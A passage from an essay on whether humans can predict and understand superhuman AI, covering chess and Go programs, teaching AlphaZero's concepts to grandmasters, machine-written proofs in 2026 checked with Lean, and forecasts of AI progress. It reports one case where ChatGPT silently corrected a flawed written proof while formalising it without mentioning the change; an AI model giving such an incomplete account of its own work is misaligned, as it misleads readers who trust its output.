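where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Two equal players have a d of 0, so each can expect a half. If a world champion with a rating of 2,800 plays a good club player with a rating of 2,000, d is 800. The bottom of the fraction is then 1 + 10⁻², or 1.01, and E is about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the champion should score about 99 points.

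Suppose the club player tries to guess the champion's moves and has an even chance of being right each time. That would be very good guessing, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves. Even so, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row would be 0.5⁴⁰, or slightly less than one in a trillion.

Long sequences of actions are usually hard to predict, whoever produces them, so this tiny number is less impressive than it looks. The chance of predicting 40 coin tosses is exactly the same, and a grandmaster could not predict a beginner's next 40 moves either, because there are so many ways to play badly. Being unable to predict a superhuman mind's exact actions would not by itself make its progress harder to understand than past progress.

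We can predict the result of a champion's game, unlike that of a coin toss. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to your probabilities, so your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs. But you would expect to lose to Deep Blue, and you might well beat RandomBlue. Suppose you thought there was a 1 per cent chance of the program giving up its queen. If Deep Blue does this, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue does it, the move is probably a mistake, and you can take the queen.

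Your forecast of the result must therefore rest partly on knowing that Deep Blue selects moves for their chance of winning and does this well, not just on your forecasts of single moves.

### A general proof of unpredictability

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extended the argument about moves to superintelligence in general. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" which actions a superintelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof has four steps:

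1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if "accurately" means predicting all or very nearly all decisions correctly. In chess, a player whose king is under attack sometimes has only one legal move, which anybody who knows the rules can predict. Often only one move is sensible, such as recapturing a piece. Predicting moves like these does not make anyone a grandmaster, because the other moves usually decide the game. Someone who correctly predicted and played 90 per cent of a champion's moves might still lose every game by blundering in the remaining 10 per cent.

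Strong human players can predict a superhuman program's moves quite often. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared professional Go players' moves with the best moves according to KataGo, a superhuman program, and found that about 40 per cent matched. A professional who assumed that KataGo would play the same move he would have played would therefore have been right about 40 per cent of the time. The study covered the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player. If the guesses were independent, the professional's chance of predicting all 30 of KataGo's moves would be about one in a trillion.

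Forecasters can do much better if they name several moves instead of one. Suppose a strong player can list five moves that include the program's choice 95 per cent of the time. The chance that all 40 of the program's moves are on the player's lists is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. The player would still not know which of the five to play, so these lists would not make them as strong as the program.

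However, a list like this may leave out the most important moves. Few professionals would have included AlphaGo's 37th move from its second game against Lee Sedol in a list of five. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators, and according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

Extra thinking time also weakens the proof. A club player with a month to study a position may find the move that a master found in three minutes. With enough time, a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes this objection, which resembles Sullivan's argument that people could run a superhuman program by hand. In both cases, the person would be far too slow to keep up.

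A person with a second copy of the program could get the answer much faster, but the copy would be computing it. Yampolskiy's third step holds only if the person predicts the superintelligence's decisions unaided and about as quickly as it makes them.

Even an unaided person could predict a superintelligence's actions if it told them its plans. Similarly, a homeowner whose builder has given her a schedule may know what he will do each day next week without knowing how to build a wall.

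Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict better than chance, so his proof doesn't support the strong claim. He also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow. A parent can't predict what a toddler will do in a playpen, but can be sure the toddler won't fall down the stairs. If every action open to a system is harmless, we don't need to know which one it will choose. With a superhuman mind, it would be hard to know that we had thought of every action open to it.

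### When we can predict the result

In his 2008 essay "Belief in Intelligence", Yudkowsky wrote that he could predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knew what Kasparov was trying to achieve. He compared this to a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport.

If he were wrong about where the friend was going, the friend's driving skill would not help him predict where they would end up. Likewise, in chess, a grandmaster may decide to let her six-year-old son win, even though the Elo formula would put her chance of winning close to 100%.

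Forecasters also need a clear measure of success. A chess game has only three possible results, and the players nearly always agree on the result. But someone who hires a brilliant architect to design a beautiful house can't be nearly as confident of liking it, because people disagree about beauty. We learn very little from a prediction that a superhuman mind would succeed until we know what would count as success.

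Elo ratings are also limited because they summarise past games. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against one of the best Go programs. Based on ratings, he had almost no chance of winning any of them. Researchers had trained another program to search for weaknesses, and Pelrine learned one of the tricks it found. He built a large ring around a group of the Go program's stones while drawing its moves elsewhere on the board. A superhuman mind entering a new field would have no record there for forecasters to use, and even a good record might hide a weakness like this.

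Some games are also so simple that extra intelligence makes no difference. A careful adult can draw every game of noughts and crosses against any opponent, however intelligent.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can predict that a program will win without understanding why its moves are good. To find out whether people can learn why, researchers have studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search procedure looks ahead at how the game might continue.

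In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) detected many human chess concepts in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network, even though it had never seen a human game.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They published the journal version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

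They began by looking inside the network. For any position on the board, each of its artificial neurons produces a number. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each neuron in a particular layer. Multiplying each neuron's number by its weight, and adding up the results, gives the position a score for that concept. They then compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences that it had considered, and looked for weights that satisfied

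v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the neurons' numbers in the preferred sequence and z⁻ for their numbers in a worse one. For example, if AlphaZero preferred a sequence because it made the rooks more active, the positions in that sequence should have higher scores for rook activity. If the point of the sequence was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. To keep each concept simple, the researchers chose weights that were as small as possible in total, which tends to make most of them zero.

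This produced many concepts, but many were already known or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet have it. Choosing a suitable earlier version for this test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They also checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remainder. Together, these two steps would leave about 17 of every 1,000 concepts.

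The researchers had some evidence that AlphaZero's games contained something new. They took 17,184 positions from its games and the same number from human games, and counted the independent directions in which the activations of the network's neurons varied. In one late layer, they counted 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The difference is about 5 per cent, so most of what the network represents may be common to both.

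The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles on their own, then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

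| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores can only change by whole puzzles, so with this split between gains, ties and losses, the usual formula gives at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, so luck is not a very likely explanation.

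But the gain may not have come from learning the concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles up at random, with only a few for each concept, so the final ones might have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned simply to look for stranger moves than usual. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, lessons on one concept worked better than lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. No grandmaster had lessons on random positions, so we can't make the same comparison for humans. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

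In a puzzle on one of the concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained why it worked. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

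Another concept was gaining space on the board even when this means having fewer pieces or pawns than the opponent. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a new one afterwards. The grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance, but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook was badly placed there and the pawn kept advancing. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult, or that the grandmaster needed more examples.

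They also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose a different one. Those answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate how much the grandmasters learned.

We can't tell from the study what proportion of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that they could teach to another program. Many of the discarded concepts were old or of little use, so they weren't necessarily too difficult for humans. But if AlphaZero had any ideas that no human could grasp, this method would have been a poor way to find them.

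It is also unclear how well anyone understood the remaining concepts. The researchers found it hard to put them into words without oversimplifying. They described the one in the bishop puzzle as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses and improving the placement of one's own pieces, which would fit many chess plans. A grandmaster might learn to recognise when such a plan is good without being able to say what the examples have in common, as people can learn to recognise a composer's style without knowing music theory.

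### What Go players learned

Whereas the chess study briefly tested four players, Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 to see how play changed across the profession. For each move, they estimated the player's chance of winning from 10,000 continuations simulated by KataGo, and compared it with the chance after KataGo's own best move. The smaller the shortfall, the higher the move scored on their quality index.

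The quality of play had improved comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but it rose sharply afterwards. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. After 2016, the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the researchers' records tended to come sooner than the previous trend would suggest.

These new moves also became much better. Before the superhuman programs, they scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After 2016, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which reduced the gap to about 0.09.

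Players might have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, so the researchers tested that explanation in several ways. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. They also found improvement later in the opening, where memorising is much harder because 99 per cent of games have become unique by move 21. Moves played immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations also improved, even though a memorised sequence would no longer help at that point.

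These tests make it unlikely that the players were only reciting, but they do not show how well the players understood the reasons for their moves. Someone who has studied many similar positions can judge a new one well without being able to explain why.

A comparison of the years before and after 2016 also can't prove that the programs caused the change. Better evidence comes from a study described in *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players. Go players with access to the new type of program improved significantly, while those serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. The review also describes a study in which younger players improved considerably more than older ones, so how much people can learn from a machine may depend partly on their age.

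AI does not seem to have led players into a completely alien version of Go. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on which opening moves players chose. This is compatible with the results of Shin and colleagues, who measured how good the moves were, because players can keep most of their openings and still play much better than before.

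Human Go play was also becoming more like machine play long before the machines existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites work in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, replayed 300 years of human matches. The later the match, the more often the program chose the same moves as the humans. Agreement rose steeply after such programs became publicly available in 2017, but the earlier rise can't have come from copying them, so humans and machines had apparently been discovering some of the same things about Go.

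### Small worlds and fixed rules

A superhuman player is unusually easy for humans to understand in a board game, because the rules are known and never change, and nothing outside the board affects the result. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. We could not be so sure which actions to rule out for a superhuman mind in the wider world.

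Feedback is also fast. A game of chess usually ends within a few hours, and a program can evaluate a move within seconds. The Go professionals could therefore test and revise a new idea many times in an afternoon. If a superhuman mind recommended a new pension system, people might have to wait forty years to see how well it worked, and would then disagree about whether something else had caused the result.

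The grandmasters also already knew every element of AlphaZero's ideas. Even a strange plan consists of moving six familiar kinds of piece around 64 squares. Hanson would expect people capable of abstract thought to follow such a plan in general terms, but so would Vinge, since Mark Twain could have learned it too. Vinge worried about thoughts that humans could not learn to understand, and chess may be too limited to involve any.

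The successes in chess and Go are therefore weak evidence about whether people could understand a superhuman mind's work in science or politics. They do show that people can learn unfamiliar ideas from machines, even ideas nobody could have predicted. But four of the best chess players in the world, who had studied the game since childhood, still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves after their lessons.

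Professional Go players have learned from the programs and improved since 2016, but the best programs still beat them in ordinary play.

However, AlphaZero could only show the grandmasters its moves and calculations. It could not explain its reasons in words, answer their questions or notice what had confused them. A superhuman mind would presumably teach better than any human, and this might make many more of its ideas understandable, although even an excellent teacher can't teach ideas that are beyond a student's mental capacity.

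## Mathematics written by AI in 2026: checking proofs and understanding them

Mathematicians can be sure that a theorem is true without understanding why, because a computer can check the proof. In 2026 AI companies published hundreds of machine-written proofs. These are a harder test of whether people can understand a machine's ideas after the fact than AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters were, because chess has only six kinds of piece, whereas a mathematician or a machine can define a new kind of object whenever it helps. The systems that wrote the proofs are very good at mathematics, but they are not superhuman minds.

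### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs in its own formal language. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column, explains, a formal proof breaks every line of an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check them mechanically. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, we can start from two rules of addition, where S(n) means the next number after n:

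a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

Since 2 is S(1) and 1 is S(0), the proof is

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4

The first two steps use the second rule, the next uses the first rule, and the rest use the definitions of 3 and 4. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if any step does not. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so mathematicians can accept one from an author they don't trust.

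If Lean accepts a proof, and its kernel has no bug that affects the check, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. People still need to check that the author has not added an axiom or used the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap to fill later.

They also need to read the statement, because it may not mean what the author intended. If we declare 3 and 5 as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will certify that 3 − 5 = 0, because its subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero. The proof is correct, but most readers would misunderstand what it proves. Fortunately, a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

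Lean also does not check the ordinary written proof that comes with the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the code might have believed the written proof.

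A correct proof may not show anyone why the theorem is true. Adding up the odd numbers from 1 always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A formal proof can show that if the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². But many people see the reason only when they picture a square of tiles and see that the next odd number of tiles is exactly enough to add an L-shaped border along two sides.

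### Unreadable proofs before 2026

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of them. They used a computer to show that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest, because a smaller one would need five colours too. The computer took more than a thousand hours, and some mathematicians were unhappy that nobody could check its work by hand. Georges Gonthier settled most of these doubts in 2005 by checking a version of the proof with Coq, another proof assistant.

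The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². For example, 3, 4 and 5 can't all be the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. Their program divided the problem into a million cases and ran for two days on 800 processor cores. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and nobody has a short explanation of why the colouring fails at 7,825.

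These programs could do almost nothing except work through cases, so an unreadable proof doesn't have to come from a superhuman mind. However, people designed and understood the strategy of both proofs. In the proofs of 2026, machines often chose the strategy as well.

People have also written mathematics that no single person can fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta's column, no human had fully understood it when the startup Axiom Math announced a formal version in November 2026. Axiom said that in the process it had found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. To judge whether machines have made mathematics harder to understand, we should compare their proofs with long human proofs like this one as well as with short ones.

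### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can speed up without limit in a finite time, at which point the equations would no longer describe it. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The proof covers two of the four official versions of the problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people have the unforced versions in mind, and these remain open. By OpenAI's account, a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started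 work, and producing and checking a Lean version took another 17 hours. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved agents to it from other problems, and passed useful ideas between groups of agents.

Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to accept the result. But he said of the 166-page paper that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". James Maynard, at Oxford, found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

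The paper was hard to understand, but its result was less of a surprise. Martin Hairer, another mathematician, told NPR that everyone had agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. He said so afterwards, so his account is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, but mathematicians may well have predicted a result that they then struggled to understand.

### How far specialists could explain it

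OpenAI described the main idea in a few sentences. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, spins faster and stretches out like spaghetti. Its speed can grow without limit while its energy stays finite, because the fast region also shrinks. If the speed doubles while the region's volume falls to an eighth, the kinetic energy there halves, because it is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed, and 1/8 × 4 = 1/2.

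The hard part is keeping the external force smooth. The equations' terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all become enormous near the end, but they nearly cancel, so the external force has to make up only the small difference.

Other researchers soon began to restate the construction in their own terms. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) sets out its core using variables that shrink along with the vortex. One of them is

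X = r²/2q

where r is the distance from the axis and q measures the size of the core as a length squared. On the plane through the middle of the vortex, q equals the time left before the breakdown. A point that keeps the same X must therefore move to half its distance from the axis when the time left falls to a quarter. Using X instead of r is like zooming in with a camera at the same rate as the vortex shrinks, so that it always fills the picture.

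*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) deduces three properties of the flow from the proof in OpenAI's manuscript. One is that the flow is exactly symmetrical about its axis inside a shrinking core. Its authors state that they did not verify the construction, so they were able to deduce these properties without checking the proof.

Specialists also recognised an idea in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. According to *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026), its first two authors had already used the same idea, Craik–Criminale amplification, in an unreleased proof. In this process, a background flow tilts and stretches a wave so that the wave grows. Alex Craik and William Criminale had studied waves of this kind in 1986, so this part of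 the machine's work was not alien. But the authors had a lot of help from AI, and Anthropic's models wrote the authors' first proof for a fluid with no external force.

So within about two months, specialists could describe the vortex, write down its leading equations and name a mechanism in the related paper. Gómez-Serrano wanted more than this. He complained that readers of the Navier–Stokes paper could not tell which parts were important, which were routine, or how the main idea connected to the rest.

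Another difficulty Bastounis and colleagues found is that the paper and the Lean code contain somewhat different proofs. One step requires a limit on how sharply a certain function can vary. To control the function's first m derivatives, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function it came from, but the Lean code uses m + 5.

The paper and the Lean code both break the original function into waves and add up a bound for each. As the frequency k rises, the bounds shrink roughly like 1/k³ in the paper and 1/k⁴ in the Lean code. The waves vary in two dimensions, so the number of them near frequency k is roughly proportional to k, and the totals behave like sums of 1/k² and 1/k³, which are both finite. Either argument can work, but the Lean code does not establish the stronger bound in the paper. The paper and the Lean code also use different formulas and reasoning for a bound involving pressure.

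Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. One of them, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who spend months on the paper are not studying exactly the proof that Lean certified, so they can't rely on the certificate when they doubt a line.

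### The manuscripts of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent.

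OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by its own count formalised 300 main results from the remaining 719 manuscripts, or about 42 per cent. Quanta's column later put the share at about a third.

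People still needed to check that the Lean statements of the formalised results matched the original problems, and on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worried mainly about the proofs without Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

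Infobae also reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, at New York University, called some of the manuscripts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that the ones he looked at had better citations of other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

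These complaints are mostly about bad writing, which can make ideas hard to understand even when they are within human ability. People edited the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable, and OpenAI has promised better explanations. If good editing makes most of the papers clear, the first reactions will be little evidence for or against Vinge's claim.

### A million lines of code

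On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium problem. Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the proof would show that the theory has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof before releasing it.

On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied. They had checked that the formal statement in about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They could vouch for the result because they understood the problem, but they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

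The machine's strategy was partly familiar, though, because it built on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that ten Balabans would have solved it by the 1990s. If he is right, human minds were capable of finding the proof, but too few people were willing to work on it.

Ten days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the AI system Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. El Mostrador's *Corea del Centro* (2026) reports that formal checkers accepted the formal proof, which has about 17 million lines, but that mathematicians still have to turn it into an argument they can understand. Manderscheid, in *From solving to 'digesting'*, describes the claim as a proof of the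 generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement, and gives its length as roughly 250,000 pages, which would take about 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

However, formal proofs are long partly because they spell out things that mathematicians take for granted. Anthropic's formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, though specialists have understood the human proof since the 1990s. We can't tell from the length of the new proof whether it contains a few clear ideas and a lot of routine work, or thousands of steps with no pattern anyone can see.

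### Can people keep up?

The optimistic reading is that people can understand machine-written mathematics if they have enough time and help. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. According to the blog stephenvantran.pages.dev (2026), nine mathematicians put the proof into readable form, compared it with earlier work and confirmed it. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the proof had already inspired further research. If so, some people understood its ideas well enough to use them elsewhere.

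Machine-written proofs may also be easier to understand when they draw on human ideas. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI released in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The poor citation is bad scholarship, but a specialist who recognises the source can use it to begin understanding the proof.

Mathematicians can also ask an AI to explain the proofs. An Hye-min (2026) describes mathematicians doing this in a report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS. It may save them a lot of time, but Lean can't check whether an explanation in words gives the real reason a proof works.

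The pessimistic reading is that people could understand any one proof but will keep falling further behind. On average, each of OpenAI's October results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If each of the 372 families needed nine mathematicians for a month, thirty teams of nine would take just over a year. Most of the results probably need much less work than that, but OpenAI could produce another batch long before the teams had finished.

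People might still understand more mathematics than before. Suppose mathematicians used to prove 50 important theorems a year and understood all of them. If machines now prove 1,000 a year and people understand 100, people learn twice as much as before but understand only a tenth of what is new. They would be in much the same position as the masters of Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner, and the volume of new mathematics would not by itself establish even the mild claim.

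To find out which reading is right, researchers could choose machine-written results at random from each year and give teams of specialists AI help and a fixed amount of time to understand them. Random selection matters because mathematicians tend to start with the results that look most interesting or easiest to explain. The teams would then have to show, without the AI, what they had learned, for example by using the main idea to solve a related problem or predicting which changes to the theorem's assumptions would make it false.

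If the teams did equally well with results from every year, and the number of important results nobody had studied stayed small, people would be keeping up. If that number kept growing while the teams still did equally well, results would be appearing faster than people could study them, even though each proof was intelligible. A steady fall in the teams' scores, even with more time and better explanations, would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the ideas were getting harder for people to grasp. Nobody could run this comparison by December 2026, when most of the proofs were only a few months old.

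## Forecasts of AI progress as AI does more of the research

The mild claim compares progress made by superhuman minds with past progress, so we need to know how predictable past progress was. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody could have predicted the part that mattered most. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument from Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism* in five steps:

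1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So people who looked for such a theory, as Marx did, were attempting something impossible.

McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected the population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

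The argument depends on the second step, which Popper defended on the grounds that nobody can know today what people will only learn tomorrow. As an article on Mises Wire explains, if we could predict future knowledge, we would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had one. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest quotes Popper's summary of the proof, that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

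If Popper was right, this limit applies to superhuman minds too, so failing to predict what a discovery will be is not evidence that a forecaster is less intelligent than the discoverer.

However, people can predict more about knowledge than Popper's conclusion suggests. Many mathematicians are confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true, although it is unproved, and a forecast needs only a probability. People can also predict when they will learn something without knowing what they will learn. In 1990 scientists planned to read the human genome within fifteen years, and in 2003 they announced that they had finished, apart from some gaps. Popper himself accepted that economists can predict what will happen under certain conditions.

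Superhuman minds can't take away the ability to predict discoveries in full detail if nobody ever had it. But we can often say roughly how fast a field is moving and which of its problems are close to being solved. As a claim about prediction, the mild claim would be true if we lost most of this ability and could not recover it with more data or better methods.

### The steady rise of an index

AI research is a good place to look for such a loss, because AI systems now do some of the work. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, combines the results of dozens of tests into one score for each AI model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

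The idea behind the index is that a model's results on any one test follow a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the share of the test the model gets right, C is the model's score on the index, D is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and a is how sharply p rises with C. A model whose score equals the test's difficulty gets half the test right.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, came out on 3 September 2026, about 1.07 years after GPT-5. At 15 points a year, the best score should have risen by 16 points in that time, to 166. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's score as 166, although Epoch has also put it at 167.

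Epoch had published a rate before Astra's score was known, which makes this a better test than one using a rate worked out afterwards. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2025), last updated on 9 December 2025, put the rate at 15.5 points a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 13 to 18. The best model at that time was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out three weeks earlier. Extrapolating from its score at the published rate gives 165 for the day of Astra's release, and the ends of the interval give 163 and 167.

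| Starting point | Score | Points a year | Forecast for 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 127.6 | 8 | 147 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | 15 | 166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | 15.5 | 165 |

Extending the trend from before April 2024 would have given a much worse forecast, about 19 points too low. Nobody made this forecast, because the index did not exist yet, but Epoch AI estimates that the rate before then was 8 points a year. The rate nearly doubled at about the time that companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

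Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* discusses Popper's warning against treating a trend as a law. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. One condition here is that companies spend more on computing every year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing by the third quarter of 2026, and that spending was quadrupling each year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to almost $640 billion a year. Spending growth will probably have to slow soon, and the index's growth may slow with it.

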